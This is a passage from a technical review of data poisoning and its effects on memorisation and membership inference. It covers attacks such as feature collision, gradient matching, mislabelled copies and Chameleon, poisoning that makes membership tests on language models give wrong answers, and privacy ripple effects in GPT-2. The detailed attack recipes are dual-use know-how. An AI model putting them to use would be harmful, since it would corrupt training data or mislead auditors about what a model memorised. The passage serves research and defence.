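cumulative sample loss = (1/T) × Σ (loss on the example at the end of epoch t)

One measure of memorisation adds up an example's loss over training, on the idea that models are slow to fit examples they have to memorise, so the loss on them stays high for longer. Ravikumar and colleagues report that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than the retraining-based measure they compare it with, because training computes the losses anyway, and that it is very good at finding mislabelled examples and duplicates. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up the gradient with respect to the input instead. *Free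 Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* uses the spread of an example's loss over training. Of the 1% of examples that this method ranked as most at risk, 92% were among the most vulnerable to strong membership tests.

These proxies are useful for searching a large dataset, but as Usynin and colleagues point out about such measures, they do not estimate self-influence directly. They measure how hard an example is to fit and do not compare models trained with and without it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows CIFAR-10 pictures that are typical of their class but hard to fit, and outliers that are easy to fit.

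An attacker can use poison to separate the two properties. In the earlier example, poisoned models get the target right 5% of the time when trained with its record and 2% without it, so its self-influence is only 0.03. But if mislabelled copies contradict the target's label, its loss stays high throughout training, which makes its cumulative sample loss high. Its curvature would probably be high too if the poison lies close to the target and has a different label. An experimenter who relied on either measure could conclude that the poison had made the models memorise the correct label, when it had stopped them from learning it.

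### Poison that makes membership tests wrong

An adversary can also target the membership test. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *What Really is a Member?*. Language models' training data contain so many quotations and paraphrases that it is often unclear what should count as a member, so they also used looser definitions, such as counting a text as a member if it shares a run of seven tokens with some training text.

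The method makes a member look like a non-member by replacing a similar training text with one that only just qualifies as similar. It makes a non-member look like a member by planting ten texts that just fail to qualify but produce nearly the same internal activity in the model as a similar text would.

Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 background texts and 500 texts of interest, and held back another 500 for comparison. They scored each membership test by the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random held-back text, so 0.5 is chance. With the seven-token definition, the best test's score on a dataset of texts about personal information fell from 0.647 to 0.089 after poisoning. Reversing that test's rankings would give a score of 0.911, well above its score on clean data. Poisoning also reversed the results of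 a method that combines evidence from many texts.

They also prove a trade-off:

advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ imitation error

Advantage is a model's average score on the target when the target is in the training data, minus its average score when it is not. The imitation error is the difference between the scores produced by the poison and those the imitated texts would produce. If the imitation is perfect, the right-hand side is zero, so a test with a positive advantage on clean data must have a negative advantage at least as large on poisoned data. In the experiments, the tests that did best on clean data were often the ones that poisoning damaged most.

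False positives and false negatives have different implications for memorisation. When only exact matches counted as members, the adversary could tamper only with non-members, and the same test fell from 0.625 to 0.022. Texts the models had never trained on received high membership scores because the models had trained on close variants. This implanting effect shows that a high membership score is not evidence of self-influence. The false negatives are less troubling. Under the looser definitions, a text can remain a "member" after the adversary has replaced it with something barely similar. A low score then counts as an error, even though it correctly indicates that the original text was not in the training data.

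The experiments cover only fine-tuning and test five methods that use the finished model's losses, one of which also uses a second model for comparison. They did not include LiRA with poisoned shadow models. The theorem also assumes that the test is a fixed function of the text and the model, but an experimenter who knows the poison can recalibrate the test by adding the same poison to the shadow models' training data. The poison then shifts the scores of shadow models trained with and without the target's record, and the remaining difference between the two groups is the effect of that record. An outside auditor who doesn't know about the poison can't recalibrate this way, and should not treat a score from a single model as proof that the model trained on a text or memorised it.

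### Which measurement to use for each claim

Counting the labels that clean and poisoned models give the target is enough to test the implanting claim, without membership tests or memorisation proxies.

Leave-one-out retraining with all four groups is the best way to test the self-influence claim if there are only a few targets. With hundreds of targets, subsampling takes less compute, but it requires every poisoned training set to contain all of P and the random draws to cover only the clean data and the targets' records. Cumulative sample loss or curvature can help choose candidate targets in clean data, but neither should be used to judge whether the poison worked.

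To test the membership claim, the experimenter should use LiRA with the full poison in every shadow model and a threshold set without using the models under test. The baseline should be LiRA on clean models with clean shadow models, because reusing the poisoned ones would make the baseline look weaker than it is. The experimenter should repeat both versions with new seeds and compare true-positive rates at the same low false-positive rate. Some shadow models are trained with the target and some without, so comparing their predicted labels gives an estimate of self-influence without training more models. This will show whether the poison has made the predicted label depend on the record, or only the model's confidence.

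## Giving a target a label chosen by the adversary

Researchers testing the implanting claim usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of retrained models that give the target the adversary's chosen label. This rate can overstate the effect of poisoning, because it includes cases where a model trained without the poison would give that label anyway.

### Mislabelled copies of the target

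An adversary who controls the labels can add the target to the training set with a wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe this as a "one-shot attack", because a network that overfits to the copy will also mislabel the target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, reason the same way from Zhang and colleagues' experiments that a network able to fit 50,000 random labels can also fit a single wrong label.

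The best evidence on how few copies are enough comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), in which Carlini and Terzis attacked a different kind of model, CLIP, which consists of one network for pictures and one for captions. Training gives a picture and its caption similar internal representations. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the closest. The adversary adds copies of the target with various captions that mention the chosen label. The captions have to vary because training could otherwise fit the pair by changing the caption's representation and leaving the picture's unchanged.

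Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models, choosing targets at random and giving each a random label out of 1,000. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three copies of the target among 3 million training pairs, and 20% of the time with 15 copies among 15 million. A clean model would give the random label only 0.1% of the time on average, so poisoning caused almost all of these successes. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy. Removing exact duplicates would not prevent this, since an adversary can add faint noise to each copy without weakening the attack.

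In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) replaced either one or 100 CIFAR-10 training images with mislabelled copies of the target. The single copy raised the probability of the chosen label far less than the 100 copies did. But they retrained the network only for the last of its ten epochs, so it trained on the single copy just once. The copy would probably have a larger effect in a normal run, where the network would train on it in every epoch.

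An adversary who can change the labels of existing training images doesn't need to add the target to the training set. *Datamodels* (2022) fits a linear formula to the results of many training runs on random subsets of the training set. The formula predicts a network's output on one test image from which training images the network was trained on, and it also identifies the training images that most affect that output. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images (0.07% of the training set) was enough to change the prediction. None of the 35 has to be a copy of the target.

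### Feature collision

Clean-label poison is harder to make because every poison image has to visibly match its label. Koh and Liang gave an early demonstration in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They retrained only the last layer of a network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, and used influence functions to find imperceptible changes to training pictures that would flip the model's prediction on a chosen test picture. The clean model classified 591 test pictures correctly. Changing two training pictures per target flipped the prediction on 77% of them, and changing ten flipped all but one.

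Shafahi and colleagues used the same task and needed only one poison picture. Their method, feature collision, starts from a base image b, an ordinary picture from the class whose label the adversary wants the target t to receive. It then looks for a picture that resembles b to a human and t to the network:

poison = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of x just before the last layer. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards that of the target t, the second keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image b, and β sets the balance between them. An image-editing program repeatedly changes the picture to bring f(x) closer to f(t), then moves the pixels part of the way back towards b.

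Suppose the target is a fish and the base image is a dog. A clean network would classify the poison as a fish, but a human labeller calls it a dog. When the developers retrain the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to move so that the poison falls on the dog side. The target has almost the same representation as the poison, so it usually falls on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 targets, one at a time, and succeeded on all of them. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, which is a large change for one added picture.

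The conditions strongly favoured the attack, however. The representation f was frozen, so training could not undo the collision. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. There were also only two classes, so any error on the target gave it the chosen label. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a 100% success rate is not generally possible when developers retrain only the last layer.

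The attack with one poison picture failed when every layer was retrained. In this test, a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 was trained for ten more epochs with the poison added. The early layers changed so that the poison's representation moved back among those of the other pictures in its labelled class, while the target's stayed where it was. In effect, training corrected the flaw in the representation that had let the poison and target collide.

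To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poison images from 50 different base images and overlaid each with the target at 30% opacity. This made it harder for the network to separate the target from all of the poisons at once. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. For attempts to get a plane classified as a frog, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 planes that the clean network classified correctly with the least confidence. The attack needed the overlays, the varied base images and the collision objective.

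A later variant called bullseye polytope surrounds the target's representation with several poisons instead of putting each one on top of it.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision depends on a representation that the adversary knows in advance. That representation does not exist yet if the developers start from random parameters. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried to control the steps that training takes.

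Each step follows the gradient of the loss on the current batch. If the target were in the training set with the chosen label, its gradient would push the parameters towards giving it that label. The adversary can't add the target, but may be able to alter other pictures so that their gradients push the same way. Geiping and colleagues measure how far the poison is from doing this:

misalignment = 1 − cos(∇L(target, chosen label), Σ ∇L(poison image, its own label))

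The sum runs over all the poison images. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Using the cosine means that only direction counts, because the size of the gradients varies too much during training to match. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a clean network, or download one, and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Select training images that already have the chosen label.
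3. Change their pixels slightly at random, by at most ε on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
4. Adjust these changes 250 times to reduce the misalignment, cropping and flipping the images at random as the developers' own program would.
5. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the set with the lowest misalignment.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that reduces the ordinary training loss also reduces the loss on the target with the chosen label. The proof doesn't guarantee continued alignment, since the adversary aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters. In the training runs Geiping and colleagues measured, the alignment was positive throughout for a poisoned network and consistently negative for a clean one.

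The tests used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 from random parameters. Each of ten random targets had one set of 500 poison images (a budget of 1%), with ε = 16, and eight networks were trained on each set. The attack's average success rate was 90%. In the same set-up, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and bullseye polytope 3.75%. MetaPoison, an earlier and much slower method that simulates several training steps for each adjustment, reached 42.5%. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8.

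Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.22% to 92.08%. The difference is about the size of the standard deviation Jordan found between clean runs of a different network. This small drop is weak evidence that the attack was selective, because overall accuracy can stay the same even when an attack affects a whole class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 training labels made a vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy remained 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could have lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

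The 90% figure also depends on the set-up. On a public benchmark with 100 fixed cases and pixel changes half as large, the success rate was 45% against ResNet-18. It was 8% against VGG11, an older kind of network, because the adversary had made the poison using ResNet-18. Making the poison with six networks of three kinds raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%. When the developers randomly cropped and flipped images and the adversary had not allowed for this, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. Spreading the same 1% budget over four targets reduced success to 36% per target.

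### Newer attacks

These methods are still in use. *SAGE* treats feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as the representative clean-label attacks for testing a new defence.

The *Infusion* attack again uses influence functions. Rosser and colleagues estimate which 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images have the most useful effect on the target. They then change the pixels of those images in the direction that should most increase the probability of the chosen label. That probability increased in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model predicted the chosen label rose from 10% to 37%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

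The starting figure is 10% because Rosser and colleagues tried all ten labels for each of 200 test images, so in 200 of the 2,000 trials the chosen label was the one the clean model already gave. The poison changed the answer to the chosen label in 547 of the other 1,800 trials, or 30%. This is lower than the rates for gradient matching, even though they retrained the network for only one epoch after altering the images. The effect weakened with longer retraining and was weakest when they trained from scratch. *Infusion* is therefore better evidence that an adversary can nudge a nearly finished model than that the same poison would work in a full training run.

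### How much success depends on the target

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured these differences by running gradient matching on the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to make the network assign each image each of the nine wrong labels, giving 900 combinations. For each combination, they altered 1% of the training images and trained eight ResNet-18 networks from different random parameters.

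The average success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the combinations, all eight networks gave the chosen label. In another 17.44%, fewer than 40% of the networks did. An experimenter who tested only a few targets could therefore conclude that the attack nearly always works or that it often fails, depending on which targets they drew.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the difficult targets without running the attack. Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which is how often clean networks get the target right over the whole course of training:

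EPA = share of correct answers on the target, over M networks and N epochs each

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 epochs, so each EPA is an average over 4,000 predictions. Networks learn a target with a high EPA early and then keep classifying it correctly. In each of the ten classes, the attacks targeted the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, using every wrong label for each image, which required training 72,000 networks.

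Among planes, the attack succeeded on 47.28% of attempts against targets with high EPA and 93.83% against those with low EPA. Clean networks classified one picture of a car correctly 99.88% of the time during training, and the attack succeeded on it in 22.22% of runs. The success rate was 90.28% for a car with an EPA of 67.75% and 98.61% for one with an EPA of 2.75%.

Clean networks almost always mislabel the last car, so some of the attacks counted as successes may have needed no poison. In a later analysis of the same targets, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the chosen label. The comparison between 47.28% and 93.83% uses the full set of attacks, so it appears to include such combinations.

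But this can't explain most of the gap. Each clean model gives a target only one label, so the rates at which clean models choose the nine wrong labels add up to at most 100% and average at most 11.1%. Even if clean models always got the low-EPA planes wrong, the average implanting effect on those planes would be at least 82.7 percentage points. For the high-EPA planes, it is at most 47.28 points.

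EPA is less useful for ordinary targets than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was −0.144, so a linear relationship accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511. EPA can still differ between targets that the finished model classifies with similar confidence. When the adversary wanted planes labelled as birds, the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on targets with an average EPA of 0.996 and 90.5% of the time on others with an average of 0.925, although the clean models' final confidence in "plane" averaged above 99.8% for both groups.

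The success rate also depends on which wrong label the adversary chooses. For ships, it averaged 67% with the most difficult label and 93% with the easiest. To predict this difference, Xu and colleagues calculate a poisoning distance, δ, the size of the smallest single step along the gradient that makes a clean model give the target the chosen label. In eight of the ten classes, δ was smaller on average for the easiest label than for the most difficult one.

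They also calculate τ, a lower bound on the poison budget, from an earlier theorem about which parameters poisoned training can reach. τ also ranked the two labels correctly in eight classes. But it applies to one particular set of parameters that mislabels the target. Any set that does so would satisfy the adversary, so τ is not the minimum budget for a successful attack.

#### Results by budget

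Xu and colleagues tested smaller budgets on pictures of dogs because these are easy to relabel with a budget of 1%. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poison budget | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (50 images) | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| 0.25% (125 images) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.5% (250 images) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.75% (375 images) | 96.3% | 100% |
| 1% (500 images) | 96.3% | 98.8% |

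At a budget of 1% the two groups are nearly the same, so an experimenter who tested only that budget would miss the difference between them. In a separate experiment, a larger budget did not make up for a difficult target. The success rate on high-EPA targets was 63.8% at a budget of 1%, 77.5% at 2% and 72.5% at 5%, while on low-EPA targets it was 97.5% at just 0.25%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies largely in the target itself. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only ten targets.

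#### Other networks and datasets

The pattern was even stronger with VGG-13, another older network. When the adversary chose the label "bird", gradient matching succeeded 21.9% of the time on high-EPA targets, 78.1% on medium-EPA ones and 100% on low-EPA ones.

Low-EPA targets were also easier to poison when Xu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 94.7% of low-EPA targets and 49.8% of high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%. Shafahi and colleagues had reported 100% success for feature collision with a frozen network, so that result evidently depended on more than freezing the representation. Shafahi's task had two classes and Xu's had ten, which is one likely reason for the difference.

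On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA failed to predict how difficult targets were to attack. Xu and colleagues tried two attacks and two chosen labels on targets from one class, with a budget of 0.05%. Low-EPA targets should have been the easiest, but they were the most difficult in three of the four comparisons. For example, gradient matching with one of the labels succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-EPA targets, 84.4% on medium-EPA targets and 25% on low-EPA targets.

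Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned the classes well enough for their answers during training to be informative. They also used only eight networks to estimate EPA here, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10. There is good evidence on CIFAR-10 that steadily learned targets are harder to poison, but this may not hold on other datasets.

### Does an implanted label count as memorised?

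The case for calling the target memorised is clearest when the adversary adds a single mislabelled copy of it. Feldman's definition applies to any training record, including the adversary's, so a copy that is enough to change the models' answer has a self-influence near 1. The models have then memorised a false label for the target. Carlini and Terzis likewise explain their attack by models' tendency to overfit their training data.

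Clean-label attacks imitate the effect of training on a mislabelled target. Geiping and colleagues designed gradient matching to reproduce that training signal, and they note that without a limit on the pixel changes, the best poison would be the target itself. In Shafahi and colleagues' attack on networks whose layers are all being trained, every poison contains a faint copy of the target under a label that is wrong for the target.

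With feature collision on a frozen network, the model also memorises the poison picture's label in Feldman's sense. A clean model would get that picture wrong, so the retrained model labels it "dog" only because it was in the training set. The error on the target is a side effect. This is cross-influence, as in the look-alike pairs that Feldman and Zhang found, except that an adversary designed the training picture.

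The case against calling this memorisation is strongest when no training point resembles the target. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines an attack as one where the target does not appear in the training data with any label and the adversary can only flip the labels of other points. The model's answer on the target must then come from generalising, even if it generalises badly.

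Gradient matching may be closer to this case than its design suggests. Geiping and colleagues found that a network's internal representations of the poison images were distributed like those of clean images. An outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisons, while random removal would have caught about 200. If a clean model would label most of the poison images correctly anyway, a model trained on them doesn't have to memorise their labels. Their combined effect on the target would then be a form of generalisation that the adversary has steered.

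*Datamodels* makes this plausible by showing how much ordinary predictions depend on small groups of training images. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer particular training images was enough to make models misclassify the test image. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. An adversary who alters a few hundred images may be exploiting this same dependence.

A success rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how models label the target. Comparing how clean and poisoned models label the poison images would help. If only the poisoned models label them correctly, they have probably memorised the poison. If clean models do too, "memorisation" is the wrong word, even if every poisoned model gives the target the adversary's label.

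Even a target taken from the test set may show the same scene as a training image. *Datamodels* reports that for roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 test images, most of the people who checked found such a match. Flipping the label of the matching training image would be almost the same as adding a mislabelled copy of the target.

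## Making the label depend on the target's own record

For the self-influence and membership claims, the adversary has to widen the gap between models that train on the target's record and models that don't. This is a different task from pushing every model towards one label.

Tramèr and colleagues designed the poison by hand. They had considered treating this as an optimisation problem, as others had done for implanted labels, but thought it too hard because the adversary would have to optimise a difference between two distributions of models rather than a single model's answer.

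### Turning an ordinary picture into an outlier

Outliers are the easiest records to identify as members of a training set, because a model has a much lower loss on an outlier when it has trained on that record than when it hasn't. The adversary can't change the target's record, but can make an ordinary picture an outlier by changing the data around it.

Suppose the target is a picture of a ship. The adversary adds eight copies of it labelled "frog", and models trained on them learn to label the picture "frog". If the original is also in the training set, its label "ship" conflicts with the copies, and fitting it changes the model in a way that no other training point would. Without the copies, the original would have little effect on the model, because models would learn to label it "ship" from thousands of other ship pictures.

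Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random as targets. For each target, they chose a random wrong label and added between 1 and 16 copies of the picture with that label. They then trained 128 networks, each on all the poison plus a random half of the clean data, so about half the networks had trained on any given target. They ran LiRA on each network in turn, using the other 127 as shadow models.

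At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate rose from 7% without poison to 59% with eight copies per target. A single copy raised it by a factor of 1.75. At a true-positive rate of 50%, LiRA's false-positive rate was 24% on clean models but only 0.05% on poisoned ones. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 22% to 69%. The kind of distortion that Mangaokar and colleagues produced is not a concern here, because every shadow model had the same poison.

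Poisoning 250 targets at once meant adding up to 4,000 mislabelled pictures, which lowered test accuracy by a few points. The targets' copies could also have reinforced one another. Tramèr and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with 50 targets, and got similar results. Records they had not targeted became no easier to identify.

The effect of poisoning depends heavily on the target. Tramèr and colleagues selected the 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures that LiRA identified least often and the 5% it identified most often, then measured both groups again on new networks so that luck in the selection could not affect the comparison. Four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate for the least-identified pictures from 0.1% to 43%. For the most-identified pictures, the rate was already 73% without poison, and the copies had little effect. One picture LiRA could identify without poison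 was a bird that CIFAR-10 itself labels "cat", an error that had already made the picture easy to identify.

Poisoning also reduces the computation needed for membership inference. Without poison, a network's confidence varies widely from picture to picture, so the guesser needs shadow models to learn what is normal for each one. With 16 copies per target, the confidences fall on a similar scale. In this setting, a guesser who used one threshold for all targets and trained no shadow models reached a true-positive rate of 43% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On clean models, the same guesser did no better than chance.

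### Which copies work

The copies must all have the same wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues compared several ways of labelling four copies. A random wrong label shared by all four worked slightly better than either the most or the least likely wrong label, but when each copy had a different wrong label, LiRA did worse at low false-positive rates than it did with no poison. They attribute this to the networks spreading their confidence almost evenly over the classes, which one more record hardly changes.

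With eight copies per target, Tramèr and colleagues also found that mislabelled exact copies worked better than any of the altered copies they tried. They added noise to the copies, rotated them or shifted them. They also adjusted the copies' pixels to make networks as confident as possible in the true label, hoping that mislabelling such a picture would further increase the influence of the correctly labelled record. They leave finding a more effective method as an open problem.

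The adversary doesn't need the exact picture. In another experiment, the adversary had only the most similar other picture in CIFAR-10, which often showed the same object from a different angle. The adversary added four mislabelled copies of this look-alike and queried the models on it. The true-positive rate for the real target fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Training on the target's record had therefore changed the models' confidence on the look-alike, which was always mislabelled in their training data. This is a form of cross-influence.

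Mislabelled pictures that don't resemble the target are much less effective. An adversary who supplied half of the training set, 12,500 random pictures all given the same label, raised the true-positive rate on everyone else's records only from 9% to 16%.

### The record matters, but the answer is wrong

These results support the membership claim, but they don't show that the poison made any model memorise the target's true label. For some targets, it had the opposite effect.

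For example, adding 16 mislabelled copies of the ship picture made the record easy to detect, but the networks no longer labelled it "ship". Even networks trained on the original picture had at most 28.5% confidence in that label, so the picture's self-influence was probably about zero both before and after the poisoning.

The question is whether a smaller dose could achieve both effects, so that models get the target right if they train on its record and wrong if they don't. Chaudhari and colleagues offer a simplified theory that helps here. It assumes that a trained model picks a label for the target at random, and that each record of the target that contradicts a label makes that label less likely by a fixed factor q. If there are k mislabelled copies and C classes, then

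p(true label) = qᵏ / (qᵏ + qᵐ + (C − 2)qᵏ⁺ᵐ)

where m is 1 if the target's own record is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The true label contradicts the k copies, the adversary's label contradicts the target's record, and each of the other C − 2 labels contradicts all of them.

With ten classes and q = 0.1, the target's self-influence falls from 0.43 with no copies to 0.30 with one and 0.08 with two. But the first copy helps a guesser who sees only predicted labels. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best achievable true-positive rate rises from 26% to 34% with one copy, then falls to 12% with two. This can happen because, when few false positives are allowed, the guesser's success depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of a correct label, while self-influence is the difference between them. Chaudhari and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they tested their attack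 on CIFAR-10.

The theory treats the target as unlike any other picture, so a clean model trained without it would choose among the ten labels at random. This is fair for an extreme outlier, but a model can learn to label an ordinary ship from the other ships in the training set. A simple way to include their effect is to count them as, say, two extra correct records of the target. With the same q, the formula then gives the following results.

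| Mislabelled copies | Correct if trained on the record | Correct if not | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 98% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 90% | 48% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 50% | 9% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |

These figures are only illustrative, because q and the amount of support are both made up. But they suggest that only a narrow range of doses may raise an ordinary target's self-influence, and that two copies too many can undo the effect. The right dose would also differ between targets, since some have more support from their class than others.

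#### Adjusting the dose for each target

Chameleon, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, chooses the number of mislabelled copies separately for each target. The adversary trains eight networks without the target's record and measures their average confidence in its true label. If the average is above 15%, the adversary adds a mislabelled copy and trains new networks, repeating this until the average falls below 15%. The adversary doesn't need to check networks trained on the record, because in the paper's experiments their confidence fell more slowly as copies were added.

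On CIFAR-10 this took an average of 1.4 copies per target, and no target needed more than about four. The average was 3.5 on a dataset of traffic signs and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, where many targets evidently needed none.

To guess whether a model had been trained on a target, Chaudhari and colleagues collected the model's labels for the target and 64 slightly altered versions, and classified the target as a member of the training set if few of the labels were wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this identified 22.8% of members on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier method that uses only labels identified 1.3% and 3.6% on models trained without poisoning. Chaudhari and colleagues adjusted the number of copies for each target. When they gave every CIFAR-10 target the same number, the best number they tried identified only 8.1% of members.

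Chameleon's result is the closest anyone has come to confirming the self-influence claim for neural networks, because its guesser uses only predicted labels. It is still a membership result, so self-influence has to be calculated from it. Half of the models had trained on any given target, so a guesser who is right a fraction *a* of the time has an advantage of 2*a* − 1. On clean CIFAR-10 models, a guesser who answered "member" whenever the model labelled the target correctly was right 57.7% of the time. Its advantage of 0.15 is the targets' average self-influence. Chameleon was right 68.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.37.

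Some of that increase did not come from the poison. The earlier label-only method, which also uses more than the target's own label, was right 62.4% of the time on clean models, an advantage of 0.25. So the poison probably did raise average self-influence, but these figures don't show by how much. The average may well have stayed below Feldman's example threshold of 0.5, though individual targets could be far above it.

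Counting predicted labels at each dose would show whether a given target's label became memorised. But Tramèr and colleagues report confidences, and Chaudhari and colleagues mostly report rates of correct guesses.

#### A replication without training

In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-copies attack on a different kind of model, a tabular foundation model. This model takes a table of labelled records in its input and uses them to predict the label of a new record, with no further training. "Membership" here means that the target's record is in that table.

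Adding 20 mislabelled copies raised LiRA's average true-positive rate across five small datasets from 17.3% to 75.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The rate rose from 4.7% to 99.8% on a credit-risk dataset, but on a blood-donor dataset it fell from 1.1% to 0.0% with ten copies and then rose to 15.0% with 20. These doses are much larger than those Tramèr and colleagues used, because 20 copies make up about 2% of a table of 1,000 records.

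In one test, Wahdany and colleagues counted how many mislabelled copies of a target an adversary must add before the predicted label flips. Targets whose record is in the table tend to need more copies. Suppose a target's label flips after four copies without its record and after six with it. With four or five copies, the model gives the true label only because the record is there, so the self-influence is 1. Using the count alone, Wahdany and colleagues identified 29.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a suitable dose must exist for a good many targets.

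This is good evidence for models that can use every record when they make a prediction, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. It is weaker evidence for trained networks, because a dose of poison that flips the label under one random seed may not flip it under another.

### Near-duplicates have the opposite effect

In Meeus and colleagues' language-model experiment, near-duplicates brought the models' answers closer to the original text but made those answers depend less on the target's own record.

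Meeus and colleagues also propose a statistic for detecting this:

influence margin = largest influence of any training record on the target / second-largest influence

The target's own record usually has the most influence on its label. When that record was unique, its average margin over the others was 9.1, so no other record had nearly as much influence. The average margin was 1.3 when the record had near-duplicates, because several records then had similar influence.

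They then trained 1,000 networks on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and looked for the lowest margins among pictures with above-median self-influence. The picture with the lowest margin had an obvious near-duplicate in the dataset, and so did the five others they examined. A low margin is therefore a useful warning that a label depends on more than one record.

The margin would help detect correctly labelled near-duplicates that an adversary planted, provided the experimenter included them in the random sampling. It would probably miss mislabelled copies, because they make the true label less likely and so have negative influence on it, while the margin compares only the two largest values. An experimenter looking for mislabelled copies should also check the most negative influences.

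Carlini and colleagues observed the same relationship in reverse when they removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10. For each of the five pictures whose exposure to membership inference increased most, removing one or two near-duplicates explained the whole increase, and the guesser's advantage rose by 42 percentage points on average.

They also point out that duplication instead makes membership easier to infer when the copies are in the training set only if the original is, because the guesser then has to tell two copies from none rather than one from none. An adversary's copies normally stay in the training set whether or not the original is there, so they hide the original's membership.

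### The interaction is local

The Privacy Onion Effect, in which deleting the most exposed records exposes others that had been safe, also shows how much a record's influence depends on its neighbours. To find which deletions mattered for a target, Carlini and colleagues scored every other training picture by how well LiRA did on the target when that picture was missing. They then deleted the 25 highest-scoring pictures and retrained. The table shows the average advantage for three groups of ten targets.

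| Targets | Advantage before | After deleting 25 chosen pictures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the original deletion of 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The increase of 0.22 is not typical, since Carlini and colleagues chose those ten targets because the larger deletion had affected them strongly. For most pictures, removing a few neighbours has much less effect. The safest targets varied, and one reached an advantage of 0.22.

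Adding poison is more powerful than removing neighbours. With four mislabelled copies, Tramèr and colleagues achieved a true-positive rate of 43% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the safest pictures, an advantage of about 0.43. The two groups of safe pictures differ, but the gap is large and the adversary used four points instead of 25.

In both experiments, the points that mattered were close to the target, and the unrelated pictures that Carlini and colleagues added had no noticeable effect. This suggests that an adversary may be able to affect one record and no others.

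A later paper, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in language models. The researchers inserted email addresses, each appearing once, into Wikipedia text and trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on it. They prompted the model 25,000 times, removed from the training data every inserted address the model had produced, and retrained. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. Five models retrained on the unchanged data produced fewer new addresses, so random variation between runs can't explain the whole effect.

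Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas deleting random pictures from CIFAR-10 in the image experiments had made no difference.

Borkar and colleagues have more direct evidence that nearby data matters. During a long training run, the model produced 177 addresses only well after it had trained on them. When the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training without the texts that shared names with those addresses, the model no longer produced 167 of them. In this case, training on similar text made an earlier record easier to extract, which an adversary might want.

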